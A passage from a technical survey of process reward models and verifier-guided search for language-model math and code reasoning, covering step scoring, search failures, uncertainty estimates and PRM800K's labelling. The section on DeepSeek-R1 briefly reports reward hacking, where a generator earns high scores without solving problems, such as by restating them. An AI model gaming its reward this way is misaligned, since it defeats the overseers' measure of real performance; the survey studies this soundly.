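According to the paper's text, step-level checking wins on both kinds of problem with the larger budget, but in its table best-of-N is still ahead on the easy ones, which matches what Snell and colleagues found. In the paper's overall comparison at matched compute, majority voting scored 70.4%, best-of-N 73.8%, beam search 76.1% and a method that adjusts g to each problem 78.5%.

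These figures are weak evidence about how often to check. The two methods used different verifiers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. The PRM was Math-Shepherd, which Liu and colleagues found to be a poor guide for the same generator. They also report 76.8% for a single solution from that generator, more than the 70.4% given here for majority voting. The paper's conclusion also contradicts its theoretical formula, in which the budget at which frequent checks start to help falls as problems get easier.

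### Scoring with an ordinary language model

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, guide a small generator without training any PRM. The generator writes k candidate chunks of 20 tokens. A larger language model reads them, and its probabilities for their tokens provide the score:

score of a chunk = average log-probability under the large model − average log-probability under the small one

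The search keeps only the top-scored chunk and continues from there. Suppose one chunk has an average log-probability of −0.4 under the large model and −0.3 under the small one, and another has −0.6 and −1.0. The first chunk scores higher under the large model alone, but the second scores higher on the difference (0.4 against −0.1) because the large model gives it a much higher probability than the small one does. In most tests, subtracting the small model's log-probability gave better results than using the large model's alone.

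The chunks have a fixed length because the large model gives longer steps higher average probabilities, whether or not they are better. Chunks of 10 or 20 tokens worked reliably. Wang and colleagues' best blocks were about 200 times as long, but their generators wrote far longer solutions and their scorer predicted success instead of plausibility.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with k = 32. A 32B model from the same family scored the chunks, and the PRM in the fourth row had 72B parameters. Minerva Math is a set of 272 harder problems.

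| Method | GSM8K | MATH, 500 problems | Minerva Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 79.7% | 63.0% | 26.1% |
| Best-of-N, scored by the 32B model | 80.7% | 52.6% | 21.3% |
| Search guided by the 32B model | 92.5% | 68.8% | 39.0% |
| Search guided by the 72B PRM | 92.3% | 69.8% | 32.4% |
| One solution from the 32B model | 94.8% | 78.0% | 50.0% |

The same kind of signal that worked poorly for choosing among finished solutions was useful during generation. In a few settings, the search's accuracy even exceeded the coverage of independent samples, which is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. With a 1B Llama generator and k = 8, the search solved 71.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with coverage of 70.5% for eight independent solutions.

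Both guided searches beat majority voting and this form of best-of-N at the same k, but not at equal compute. With k = 32, the 32B model reads every candidate chunk, which adds up to far more tokens than one complete solution. If it had written one solution itself, it would have used much less computation and, as the last row shows, been more accurate. Reading many chunks in parallel can be faster than writing, so the method may still save time, but Chegini and Feizi don't report running times.

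The comparison matched the two searches by the number of scoring rounds, but solution lengths still differed. With k = 8 on GSM8K, the PRM-guided solutions were 80% longer than those guided by the large model. The trained PRM also kept an advantage with a stronger generator. For Qwen2.5-7B with k = 16, average accuracy over five test sets was 65.2% with the 72B PRM, 63.7% with an ordinary 72B model as scorer and 60.1% with majority voting. A single solution from the 72B model averaged 64.1%.

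### Revising whole solutions

Step scores can also guide the rewriting of complete solutions. The method in *PRISM* (2026) starts with ten solutions and improves them over five rounds. The verifier is the generator itself, prompted to judge each step, and a fixed rule turns its verdicts into a score s between 0 and 1. Each round has three parts:

1. Give each solution a weight w = s^(1/0.8).
2. If a few solutions hold most of the weight, copy them in place of weak ones, but let no solution fill more than 30% of the places.
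3. Rewrite each solution using the verifier's comments, and accept the new version with probability min(1, (new s / old s)^(1/0.8)).

The test in the second part uses the effective sample size, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²). If two solutions have weight 1 and the other eight have 0.05, the effective sample size is 2.9, which is below the threshold of 5, so the method makes copies. In the third part, a rewrite that halves the score still has a 42% chance of acceptance, which lets the search leave a solution that scores well but doesn't lead to a correct answer. After the last round, weighted voting picks the answer.

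The table shows results with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on two competitions with 30 problems each and on 120 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The costs are estimates from token counts.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting, 10 solutions | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
| Score-weighted voting, no rewriting | 77.8% | 59.7% | 64.7% | $1.01 |
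| Rewriting with comments, then majority voting | 84.4% | 70.0% | 63.4% | $6.60 |
| Repeatedly merging solutions, then majority voting | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| PRISM, then majority voting | 87.8% | 72.2% | 71.7% | $6.76 |
| PRISM, then score-weighted voting | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |

PRISM clearly beat majority voting, but it used nearly eight times as much compute, and the paper doesn't report a vote over 70 or 80 solutions for comparison. A fairer comparison is with the method that also comments on and rewrites every solution but has no scores to decide which rewrites to accept. PRISM scored 2.2 to 8.3 points higher than that method with about the same compute and the same final vote. Merging solutions, which used no step scores, took 40% less compute than PRISM and did better on HMMT. On AIME, it scored 2.2 points below PRISM's best result, a difference of less than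 one problem.

The step scores were useful but imperfect. On GPQA, PRISM's rewriting corrected more wrong solutions than it spoiled right ones, by a wider margin than the other methods did. But the number of accepted rewrites correlated only weakly with improvement, from 0.02 on HMMT to 0.17 on GPQA. In experiments with Qwen3 models, a larger verifier gave better results.

### From mathematics to code

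In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen and colleagues trained two PRMs from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematical solutions and the other on programming solutions. Each PRM then chose among finished programs from three generators, with eight programs per task from two of them and four from the third. The table shows the results for a 7B coding model that generated eight programs per task.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
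| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority voting | 81.5% | 73.7% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| PRM trained on mathematics | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| PRM trained on code | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |

Across three generators and four test sets, the mathematics PRM beat majority voting in 11 of 12 cases and did about as well as the code PRM. This may not mean that skill at checking mathematics carries over to code, because the 72B base model already had extensive programming knowledge, and either kind of training may simply have led it to output judgements it could already make. Majority voting is also a weak baseline for code, since two correct programs are seldom identical.

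This test used best-of-N, so it doesn't show whether a mathematics PRM can guide a search through unfinished programs. PRISM used step scores during inference on LiveCodeBench, but they came from a prompted verifier instead of one trained on mathematics. It scored 80.3% on version 5 of the benchmark and 72.8% on version 6, compared with 74.2% and 71.1% for repeatedly merging solutions. The paper gives no results for majority voting or best-of-N on either version.

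## Why more search can stop helping

Sampling more candidates raises the chance that at least one is right, but also the chance that at least one is wrong in a way the verifier misses. Accuracy can therefore stop rising as a search grows, or even fall, as Snell and colleagues found for beam search on easy problems.

### How selection favours a verifier's errors

Every verifier sometimes scores a wrong step above a right one. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from a beam search on a MATH problem, where Math-Shepherd's PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct one. The more candidates a search considers, the more likely they are to include an overrated step like this. A random choice would rarely pick that step, but a search keeps the candidates with the highest scores, which favors overrated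 steps.

Suppose 1% of wrong candidates fool the verifier, meaning that it scores them above every right one. The chance that at least one of N wrong candidates does so is

1 − 0.99^N

which is 8% for 8 candidates and 63% for 100. A step-by-step search also has to choose many times. If it meets eight wrong candidates in each of ten rounds, the chance that at least one fools the verifier is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%.

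Now suppose that 20% of a generator's complete solutions are right. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample includes a right solution and none that fools the verifier, which happens with probability 0.992^N − 0.792^N:

| Solutions sampled | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 20% | 57% | 78% | 86% | 77% | 45% |

These numbers are calculated as if the verifier's errors were independent and equally common on every problem. In practice, a generator often repeats the same mistake, and a verifier that misses it once will probably miss it every time. Errors then affect fewer problems than the formula implies, but on those problems even a small sample may be full of overrated solutions.

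The calculation also assumes that overrated solutions outrank every right one. If they only tie with the highest-scored right ones, accuracy levels off instead of falling. For example, if the verifier gives its top score to half of the right solutions and 1% of the wrong ones, about 93% of the top-scored solutions are right, no matter how many solutions the generator samples. Whether more search does harm therefore depends on how often the verifier's highest scores are wrong.

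### When search falls behind repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search*, Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws solutions independently. They fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and tested them on GSM8K and MATH-500. They used two kinds of verifier, a value model trained on final answers and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. They sampled eight candidate steps for each path kept in the beam search, ran each experiment three times, and measured coverage.

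Search was far ahead of repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but it improved more slowly as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search started more than 20 percentage points ahead, but it was behind at 16 solutions and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-model search at four solutions.

The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. Level 5 is the hardest. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left that level's problems out of training.

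| Test problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
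| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search lost the most on harder problems, which it is supposed to help with. Unfamiliar problems increased the loss by 6 to 9 points for the value model, but by only 1 to 2 points for the PRM. The verifier may not account for all of this increase, because the generator had not trained on those levels either.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates in each round. They counted a path as valid if at least one of several rollouts from it reached the right answer, using 4 rollouts on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the generator had produced valid paths and the verifier had discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator had produced no valid path at some step. These percentages are for the value model only. They are also somewhat uncertain, because a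 path that could lead to the right answer can fail in every rollout, so the search may have kept some such paths.

Rare, independent errors can't explain so many failures. If each of 64 candidates has a 1% chance of fooling the verifier, the chance that eight do so in the same round is less than one in a million. The verifier must have misjudged a much larger share of the candidates on some problems. This could easily happen in beam search, where many candidates share a parent and inherit any mistake in it.

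Coverage did not improve, and sometimes fell, when the search still kept eight paths but chose them from more candidates. Yu and colleagues also looked at the first round alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifier's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if at least one of the sampled solutions is right, which assumes that a right one will be chosen in the end. That is realistic when a proof checker or a set of tests can identify the right solution. Without one, 32 varied solutions that include a single right one may be less useful than 32 similar solutions that are mostly right. Once a problem has one right solution, any more that search produces do not raise coverage.

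However, the comparison matched the number of finished solutions, and search generated about eight times as many steps for each one. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports figures that allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K with Mistral, a single solution from value-model search was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 52.9% for an ordinary sample. But eight ordinary samples, which take about as much generation as one searched solution, had a coverage of 84.7%. Search was therefore already behind on coverage at equal compute. The single searched solution could still be the better option for someone with no way to choose among the eight samples.

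The verifiers were also fairly weak. Math-Shepherd's labels are noisy, and Yu and colleagues did not try larger verifiers or more training data. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* found that search guided by Qwen's PRMs kept improving as the compute budget grew. However, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search with a 7B Qwen generator and its associated PRM did not beat best-of-N on 23 mathematical reasoning problems, despite using more compute. The PRM's scores were poor estimates of the chance of success and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Best-of-N avoids part of this problem because it chooses only among finished solutions.

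### Keeping more paths and relying less on scores

Keeping more paths can protect a search, since a few overrated candidates then can't push out every valid one. In Yu and colleagues' test of the first round, keeping up to 16 paths brought the verifier closer to a perfect selector, but a large gap remained. Methods such as DVTS and REBASE, which spread the search over different prefixes, also help when the overrated candidates come from the same parent.

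Another option is to choose partly at random. Yu and colleagues gave each candidate a chance of selection proportional to e^(score/T), so a higher temperature T makes the scores matter less. They applied this rule to the selection rounds of finished value-model searches and measured how much more often it kept at least one valid path:

| Test problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
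| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| MATH | +2.8 | +5.4 | +6.1 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +8.7 | +11.8 | +11.2 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +5.3 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one with a score of 0. On MATH, an almost random choice therefore preserved a valid path more often than the verifier's ranking did. But the test measured only whether any of the eight kept paths was valid, which favours variety, and it measured each round separately. A search should still use its verifier, because choosing at random in every round would lose the guidance that put search ahead with one solution.

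Yu and colleagues also tried finishing each candidate once and scoring the complete solution with the same verifier. Using only this new score raised selection accuracy by 1.7 to 6.0 points, but averaging it with the original score slightly reduced accuracy on MATH. The extra generation takes a lot of compute, and in Snell and colleagues' experiments, a similar method called lookahead search generally didn't help enough to justify the compute it used.

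### Estimating how reliable a score is

A search could be more selective about which scores to discount if the verifier also produced an uncertainty estimate for each one. In their example, Song and colleagues rescored each step several times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The overrated wrong step's scores had a variance of 0.032 (a standard deviation of about 0.18), compared with 0.001 (about 0.03) for the right step.

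The paper's search method rescores an uncertain candidate if it could plausibly compete with the best of the more certain ones. Rescoring adds fairly little time, since generating one step took as long as about 18 scoring passes. According to the paper's plots for MATH-500, the method beat best-of-N, beam search, REBASE and DVTS with the same amount of compute for several pairs of generator and PRM.

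Song and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a search that relies on single scores loses accuracy in proportion to its number of steps, T:

loss ≥ T × ε × ρ × Δ

Let ε be the chance that a round includes a candidate unlike the PRM's training data, ρ the minimum chance that such a candidate leads to a wrong choice, and Δ the minimum loss from that choice. With ε = 0.10, ρ = 0.30 and Δ = 0.20, the loss over ten steps is at least 6 percentage points. If the search rescores candidates more often at deeper steps, the loss over T steps grows no faster than about √(T ln T).

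This better result assumes that repeated scores average out to the true value. The proof adds an exploration bonus to each score, but the bonus is the same for every candidate in a round, so it can't change their order. All of the improvement comes from averaging away random error, and averaging doesn't help if the PRM consistently overrates a step.

In their follow-up, Yu and colleagues built uncertainty into the value model by giving it ten slightly different output layers, whose scores tend to diverge on text unlike the training data. The search draws a random score for each candidate from its range of predictions, keeps the candidate with the highest draw, and repeats this until it has enough paths. On GSM8K with 16 solutions, this raised coverage from 85.8% to 90.5%, about level with repeated sampling at 90.8%. With one solution, it reduced coverage from 75.4% to 67.8%.

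The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from estimating uncertainty, because it didn't compare the method with the plain random selection from the earlier paper. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is ineffective on MATH, where the value model is too inaccurate, and that it can't catch errors the model makes with confidence.

### Knowing when to stop

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* introduces BetaPRM, which predicts a success probability μ and a second number, κ, for how much to trust it. It learns both from the number of successful rollouts out of 16. The uncertainty of a step's score is

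σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Two steps can both score 0.80, for example, but have a σ of 0.20 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 63.

The tests of BetaPRM used problems with images, most of them mathematical. It chose among 16 finished solutions by average step score, with a penalty for uncertain steps. Average accuracy across four test sets was 1.29 to 3.37 points higher than with an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model.

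They then used σ to decide how much to generate. Their method starts with a few solutions and stops if the best one's pessimistic score is higher than every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise, it goes back to a doubtful step in the strongest rival and samples new continuations from there. It used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 and was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate.

One variant of this method gives direct evidence that more candidates can reduce accuracy. The variant has no stopping rule, so it always uses the full budget of 16 candidates. It scored 1.2 to 2.6 points lower than the original method on every test set with both base models, and it never beat ordinary best-of-16.

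BetaPRM's κ measures how well the training rollouts support a score, so it doesn't account for a change of generator. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error:

score − V(your generator) = [score − V(rollout model)] + [V(rollout model) − V(your generator)]

Suppose a PRM scores a prefix at 0.80, the model that produced its training rollouts succeeds from that prefix 70% of the time, and your weaker generator succeeds 45% of the time. The PRM overestimates your generator's chance of success by 0.35. Prediction error accounts for 0.10 of this, and the change of model accounts for the other 0.25.

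BayesianPRM has several output layers and a small network that learns how much weight to give each one for a given prefix. It then shifts weight towards the lower predictions by multiplying each layer's weight by e^(−score/β). If two equally weighted layers predict 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.70, and with β = 0.5 the adjusted score is 0.62. If both had predicted 0.70, the score would stay at 0.70. Because the adjustment lowers the scores on which the layers disagree, it can change the ranking of solutions.

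On four sets of problems with images, BayesianPRM's average calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for an ordinary PRM. In best-of-16, the gain was more modest:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One solution | 51.8% |
| Majority voting | 54.3% |
| Ordinary PRM | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 56.5% |

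Qiao and colleagues tested their scores only for choosing among complete solutions, so it is unclear whether the scores would let a step-by-step search grow larger before it stops helping. In this study, BetaPRM's success predictions were less well calibrated than the ordinary PRM's, although it still chose solutions slightly better.

### Letting an exact checker decide

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) describes another way to avoid choosing overrated solutions. Its method, ADAP, uses scores only to decide which solutions to check first, and accepts a solution only if it passes an exact test, such as running a program against hidden test cases. An overrated solution that fails the test wastes one check but doesn't become the final answer.

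If we knew the chance of passing at each score, the strategy that takes the least effort would be simple. Suppose generating and scoring a solution takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. One solution in ten has a high score and a 50% chance of passing, and the rest have a 1% chance. It is best to check only the high-scoring ones. Finding one takes 10 units on average and checking it takes another 10. Half of them pass, so a correct solution takes 40 units on average.

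Because these chances are unknown in practice, ADAP begins with a small batch and checks the top-scored solutions. If none passes, it does more generating and checking in each later round. Dughmi and colleagues prove that its expected total work is at most 154 times the minimum, as long as a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. The bound is very loose, but it holds for problems of any difficulty. The condition on scores excludes the worst case described at the start of this section, in which the highest scores belong mostly to wrong solutions.

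ADAP solved all 27 competition mathematics problems and all 83 programming problems it was tested on, each of which had at least one right solution among the samples. It used 2.9 times less compute on mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming than the smallest fixed budget that also solved them all. The best fixed budget with the same average compute as ADAP succeeded in 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

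The mathematics results also show that overrated solutions are common on hard problems. Even with budgets chosen in hindsight, finding a correct solution took 46 checks on average, so about 45 wrong solutions ranked above the first correct one. The checker compared answers with the published ones, which isn't possible for a new problem. The method is therefore more useful for code and formal proofs, which can be checked without a known answer.

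### Why DeepSeek set PRMs and tree search aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model by reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for correct final answers. A section on unsuccessful attempts covers PRMs and Monte Carlo tree search. It gives no measurements, and the researchers caution that their failures don't rule out developing good reasoning models with either approach. They accepted that PRMs can help rank finished solutions or guide a search, but thought the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

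One of their three reasons for setting PRMs aside was that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* has since shown that search can work without defining steps, by scoring fixed-length blocks instead. Such blocks work for a model that estimates the probability of success, but a model that judges correctness still needs some unit to judge.

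Another objection was that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. This objection is much weaker now. Keeping only the labels on which rollouts and a judge agree has produced far better labels than using rollouts alone, and general reasoning models have become much better at finding mistakes. But Olympiad-level proofs were still hard for judges to check in late 2025.

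The remaining reason was reward hacking, in which a generator learns to earn high scores without solving the problem. DeepSeek's researchers considered this inevitable with a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes resources and complicates the process. Setlur and colleagues' later work supports this concern, because their generator learned to restate problems for reward. Rewarding progress instead fully solves this only if the PRM estimates progress exactly. Training also searches a very large number of solutions for high scores, so the argument about selection applies even more strongly to training. The later version of the DeepSeek paper recommends rewards that resist hacking, based on fixed rules or on a language model that compares answers with a known one.

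DeepSeek struggled with tree search because text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position offers moves. The researchers limited how far the search could expand each prefix, but this could trap the search among mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step, so they could not get the generator and the value model to improve each other repeatedly, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had done in Go. The failures that Yu and colleagues traced to their value model fit this account.

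None of this rules out tree search when a trained model answers a question, and *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that tree search could complement long reasoning. But on the 2024 AIME, a verifier could have added little to simple voting. A single R1 solution was correct 79.8% of the time, a majority vote over 64 solutions was correct on 86.7% of problems, and at least one of the 64 was correct on 90.0%. The competition had 30 problems, so a perfect verifier would have solved only one more than voting did.

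## Choosing what to label: convincing wrong answers

Solutions that a PRM overrates can ruin a search, but they are also among the most useful for people to label. Active learning means using a model's current predictions to choose which examples people label next. Lightman and colleagues used it to find "convincing wrong answers", which are solutions that their current PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. They estimate that labelling these is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions.

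### The argument for the rule

One solution that got past their large PRM concerns two dog walkers. Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali, and the problem asks for x. The solution sets up the right equation and reaches −16x + 48x − 4x² = 12x. In the next line, it subtracts 12x from the left side but not from the right:

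−4x² + 20x = 12x

The remaining algebra is correct and gives x = 2, but the answer should be 5.

The argument for labelling such a solution is that the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly. A wrong final answer means that at least one step is wrong, and a high score for the whole solution means that the PRM scored every step highly, including the wrong one. A correct label on that step will therefore contradict the PRM's score.

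The second premise depends on how the PRM scores a whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, and since none is above 1, no step can score lower than the product. If a solution scores 0.80, its first wrong step therefore scores at least 0.80. The training loss for a wrong step with score s is −log(1 − s), so the loss for that step is at least 1.61. For a wrong step that the PRM scores at 0.05, the loss is only 0.05.

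The final-answer check supplies information that the PRM doesn't have. Without it, annotators would mostly read highly rated solutions that are correct. The check takes almost no compute, and a wrong final answer shows that the solution contains a mistake, so the annotator only has to find it.

Best-of-N would wrongly return many of these solutions. When the top-scored solution to a problem has a wrong answer, best-of-N fails on that problem, and that solution is among the first to be labelled. Running the search on training problems therefore produces the data for correcting the PRM.

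The answer to the algebra problem from the first section is 14. Suppose the generator writes six solutions to it, and the budget covers labels for two. The scores are invented.

| Solution | Final answer | PRM score | Checker's verdict | Label it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14 | 0.93 | Right | No |
| B | 35 | 0.88 | Wrong | Yes |
| C | Fourteen | 0.81 | Wrong | Yes |
| D | 7 | 0.64 | Wrong | No |
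| E | 14 | 0.40 | Right | No |
| F | 6 | 0.05 | Wrong | No |

Solution B does the algebra correctly but gives the denominator instead of the numerator. Best-of-6 would return A, or B if the generator had not produced A. Training the PRM on Solution F would improve it very little, because the PRM already rejects that solution.

This rule targets solutions that the PRM rates too highly, but a search can also fail because the PRM rates a good solution too low. E may be such a solution. No annotator reads it under this rule, so the error would go uncorrected.

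### Where the premises fail

Solution C is correct, but the checker didn't recognise "fourteen" as 14. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checking sometimes misgrades solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, cites a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) and no false positives. It also cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. In *TinyV* (2025), the false-negative rate exceeded 50% for one source of problems, and differences in language were the most common cause.

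Ranking by PRM score makes this problem worse. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 solutions, half of them right, and the checker rejects 2% of the right ones. The rejected pile holds 500 wrong solutions and 10 right ones. If the PRM gives a high score to 80% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, 25 wrong solutions and 8 right ones in the pile score high, so 24% of the supposed "convincing wrong answers" are right. If a better PRM gives a high score to only 1% of wrong solutions, the share rises to 62%.

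With human annotators, this mostly wastes labels, because they would mark every step of C correct, as the PRM already predicted. It would do more harm if a program assumed that every rejected solution contained a mistake, because the PRM would then learn to reject good reasoning.

A wrong solution can rank highly even if the PRM gave its mistaken step a low score. One low score hardly changes an average, so a high rank is much better evidence of a missed mistake when step scores are multiplied. Even then, the top-ranked wrong solution to a problem may have a mediocre score. Only a product above 0.5 guarantees that the PRM rated every step more likely right than wrong. Multiplying also penalizes long solutions, so a long wrong one may never reach an annotator, even if none of its steps has a low score.

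The argument also assumes that the scores measure correctness. If a PRM instead predicts the probability that the generator will succeed, a high score at the end of a finished wrong solution is still an error, but a high score at the step containing the mistake may not be, because the generator might have recovered.

Even a perfectly calibrated PRM would give some wrong solutions high scores. Of 100 solutions that it scores at 0.90, about ten would be wrong. Training on those ten alone would train the PRM to treat all similar solutions as wrong, so the training set also needs some correct solutions with similar scores.

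The rule requires some way to check the outcome. For code, tests can replace a known answer, but for a proof, a careful reading may be the only way to tell A from B. Lightman and colleagues expect answers to be harder to check in more complex domains. Even where answers can be checked, the rule leaves out solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which are common on Olympiad problems.

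### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

The first phase of labelling gave the researchers a starting set of about 40,000 step labels. Each of the ten rounds in the second phase, which they call generations, went as follows:

1. The generator wrote N solutions to each problem.
2. A program checked the final answers.
3. The current PRM ranked the solutions, and annotators received the highest-scored ones with wrong answers.
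4. The researchers retrained the PRM with the new labels before the next generation.

Retraining the PRM should keep annotators from labelling the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Once the PRM has learned to catch an algebra slip, solutions with that slip fall in the ranking and solutions with other mistakes take their place.

The researchers tried selecting the K highest-scored wrong answers for each problem, and also the K highest-scored across the whole dataset. Selecting across the dataset puts more labels where the PRM is most overconfident, but it could leave many problems with no labels. Comparing the two methods at full scale was too expensive.

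The phases produced very different mixtures:

| | First phase | Second phase | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

In the first phase, solutions continued from a good candidate step, so most ended correctly even though many candidates were bad. Second-phase solutions were mostly wrong, but a wrong solution can still contain mostly correct steps. The flawed algebra solution from the first section, for example, would add four correct steps and one wrong one, so 80% of its labels would be positive. A PRM can therefore learn from many correct and incorrect steps even when few solutions in the dataset are correct.

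The 13.2% of solutions with correct endings came partly from grading errors like the one in solution C. The researchers also added some correct solutions by hand.

This selection makes it harder to explain why PRM800K has done well in later comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared it with rollout-labelled data drawn from six to eight varied responses to each question, and they did not use a PRM to pick the most convincing errors. PRM800K's advantage at locating mistakes could therefore come from its human labels, its choice of solutions, or both.

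### The experiment behind the 2.6-fold estimate

Lightman and colleagues tested the rule in the same small-scale setup as their second comparison of PRMs and ORMs, with the large PRM in place of the annotators:

1. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem.
2. The selector scored 1,000 new solutions to each problem.
3. They chose some of these for labelling. The selector's highest-scored wrong answers made up 80%, and the other 20% were the highest-scored solutions that remained, right or wrong.
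4. The large PRM labelled the chosen solutions, and a new small PRM learned from those labels.
5. They measured how often the new PRM picked a right answer from 500 solutions, and compared it with PRMs trained on random solutions.

If five of the six solutions in the table were to be labelled, B, C, D and F would make up the 80% and A would be the fifth. In the experiment, a budget of ten meant choosing eight solutions with wrong answers and two others from a pool of 1,000. The 20% kept the dataset from containing too many wrong solutions.

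Lightman and colleagues fitted a line to the results for each method and compared the slopes. A gain of 2.6 means, for example, that 50 selected solutions are worth as much as 130 random ones. But slopes alone don't give a single ratio like this. Lightman and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of labelled solutions on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line has the form

accuracy = a + b log n

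Setting the two lines equal gives the number of random solutions needed to match n selected ones:

random solutions = C × n^(b_selected / b_random)

The constant C depends on the intercepts. If the slopes are equal, selection saves the same factor C at every budget. If the selected line is steeper, the saving grows with the budget. Lightman and colleagues don't report the fitted lines or a margin of error for the ratio, although they repeated the training with three random seeds. Their 2.6 is best read as a rough average over the budgets they tested.

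The estimate also counts labelled solutions rather than hours of work, and a person may need longer to find a convincing mistake than an obvious one. Generating and scoring 1,000 candidates per problem takes compute, although this probably costs much less than the human labels it saves.

At the largest budget, 200 solutions per problem, the PRM trained on selected data fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues think this is because 200 is a large share of a pool of 1,000, which made the chosen solutions less varied. The pool probably also runs out of convincing mistakes. A budget of 200 requires 160 wrong answers, but a problem that the generator solves 90% of the time has only about 100 wrong answers in the pool. Somewhat harder problems may have enough wrong answers, but many will resemble solution F.

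### How much the estimate can support

The large PRM was trained on PRM800K, which the researchers had built with the same selection rule. It was therefore trained mainly on convincing mistakes and may label them unusually well. If so, selection could help less with other annotators than it did in this experiment.

The experiment may also understate the gain. People who labelled PRM800K could see the correct final answer, so anyone who reached the end of a wrong solution without finding a mistake knew to look again. The large PRM did not have the correct answer to check against. It would presumably have labelled the faulty line in the dog-walking solution correct, and a small PRM trained on that label would have learned the error. Choosing convincing solutions makes such cases more common. The large PRM also leaned slightly towards positive labels, so the researchers set a low threshold for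 rejecting a step.

Human labels have errors too. *Checking the Checkers* cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are affected by wrong references. If annotators tend to miss the same subtle mistakes as the PRM, some of the most valuable solutions will get the wrong label.

The comparison with random solutions also combines two changes, since the selected solutions were both more often wrong and more highly rated. Without a third group of wrong answers chosen at random, it is unclear how much the PRM's ranking contributed. The researchers report only one mixture, 80/20, so there is no evidence that it is the best.

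Retraining the selector is the least certain part of the procedure. Lightman and colleagues tried it during the small experiment, but it was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting PRMs were no better. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence. The selector for PRM800K was retrained between generations, and no comparison shows whether a fixed selector would have produced a worse dataset.

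### Evidence from other selection experiments

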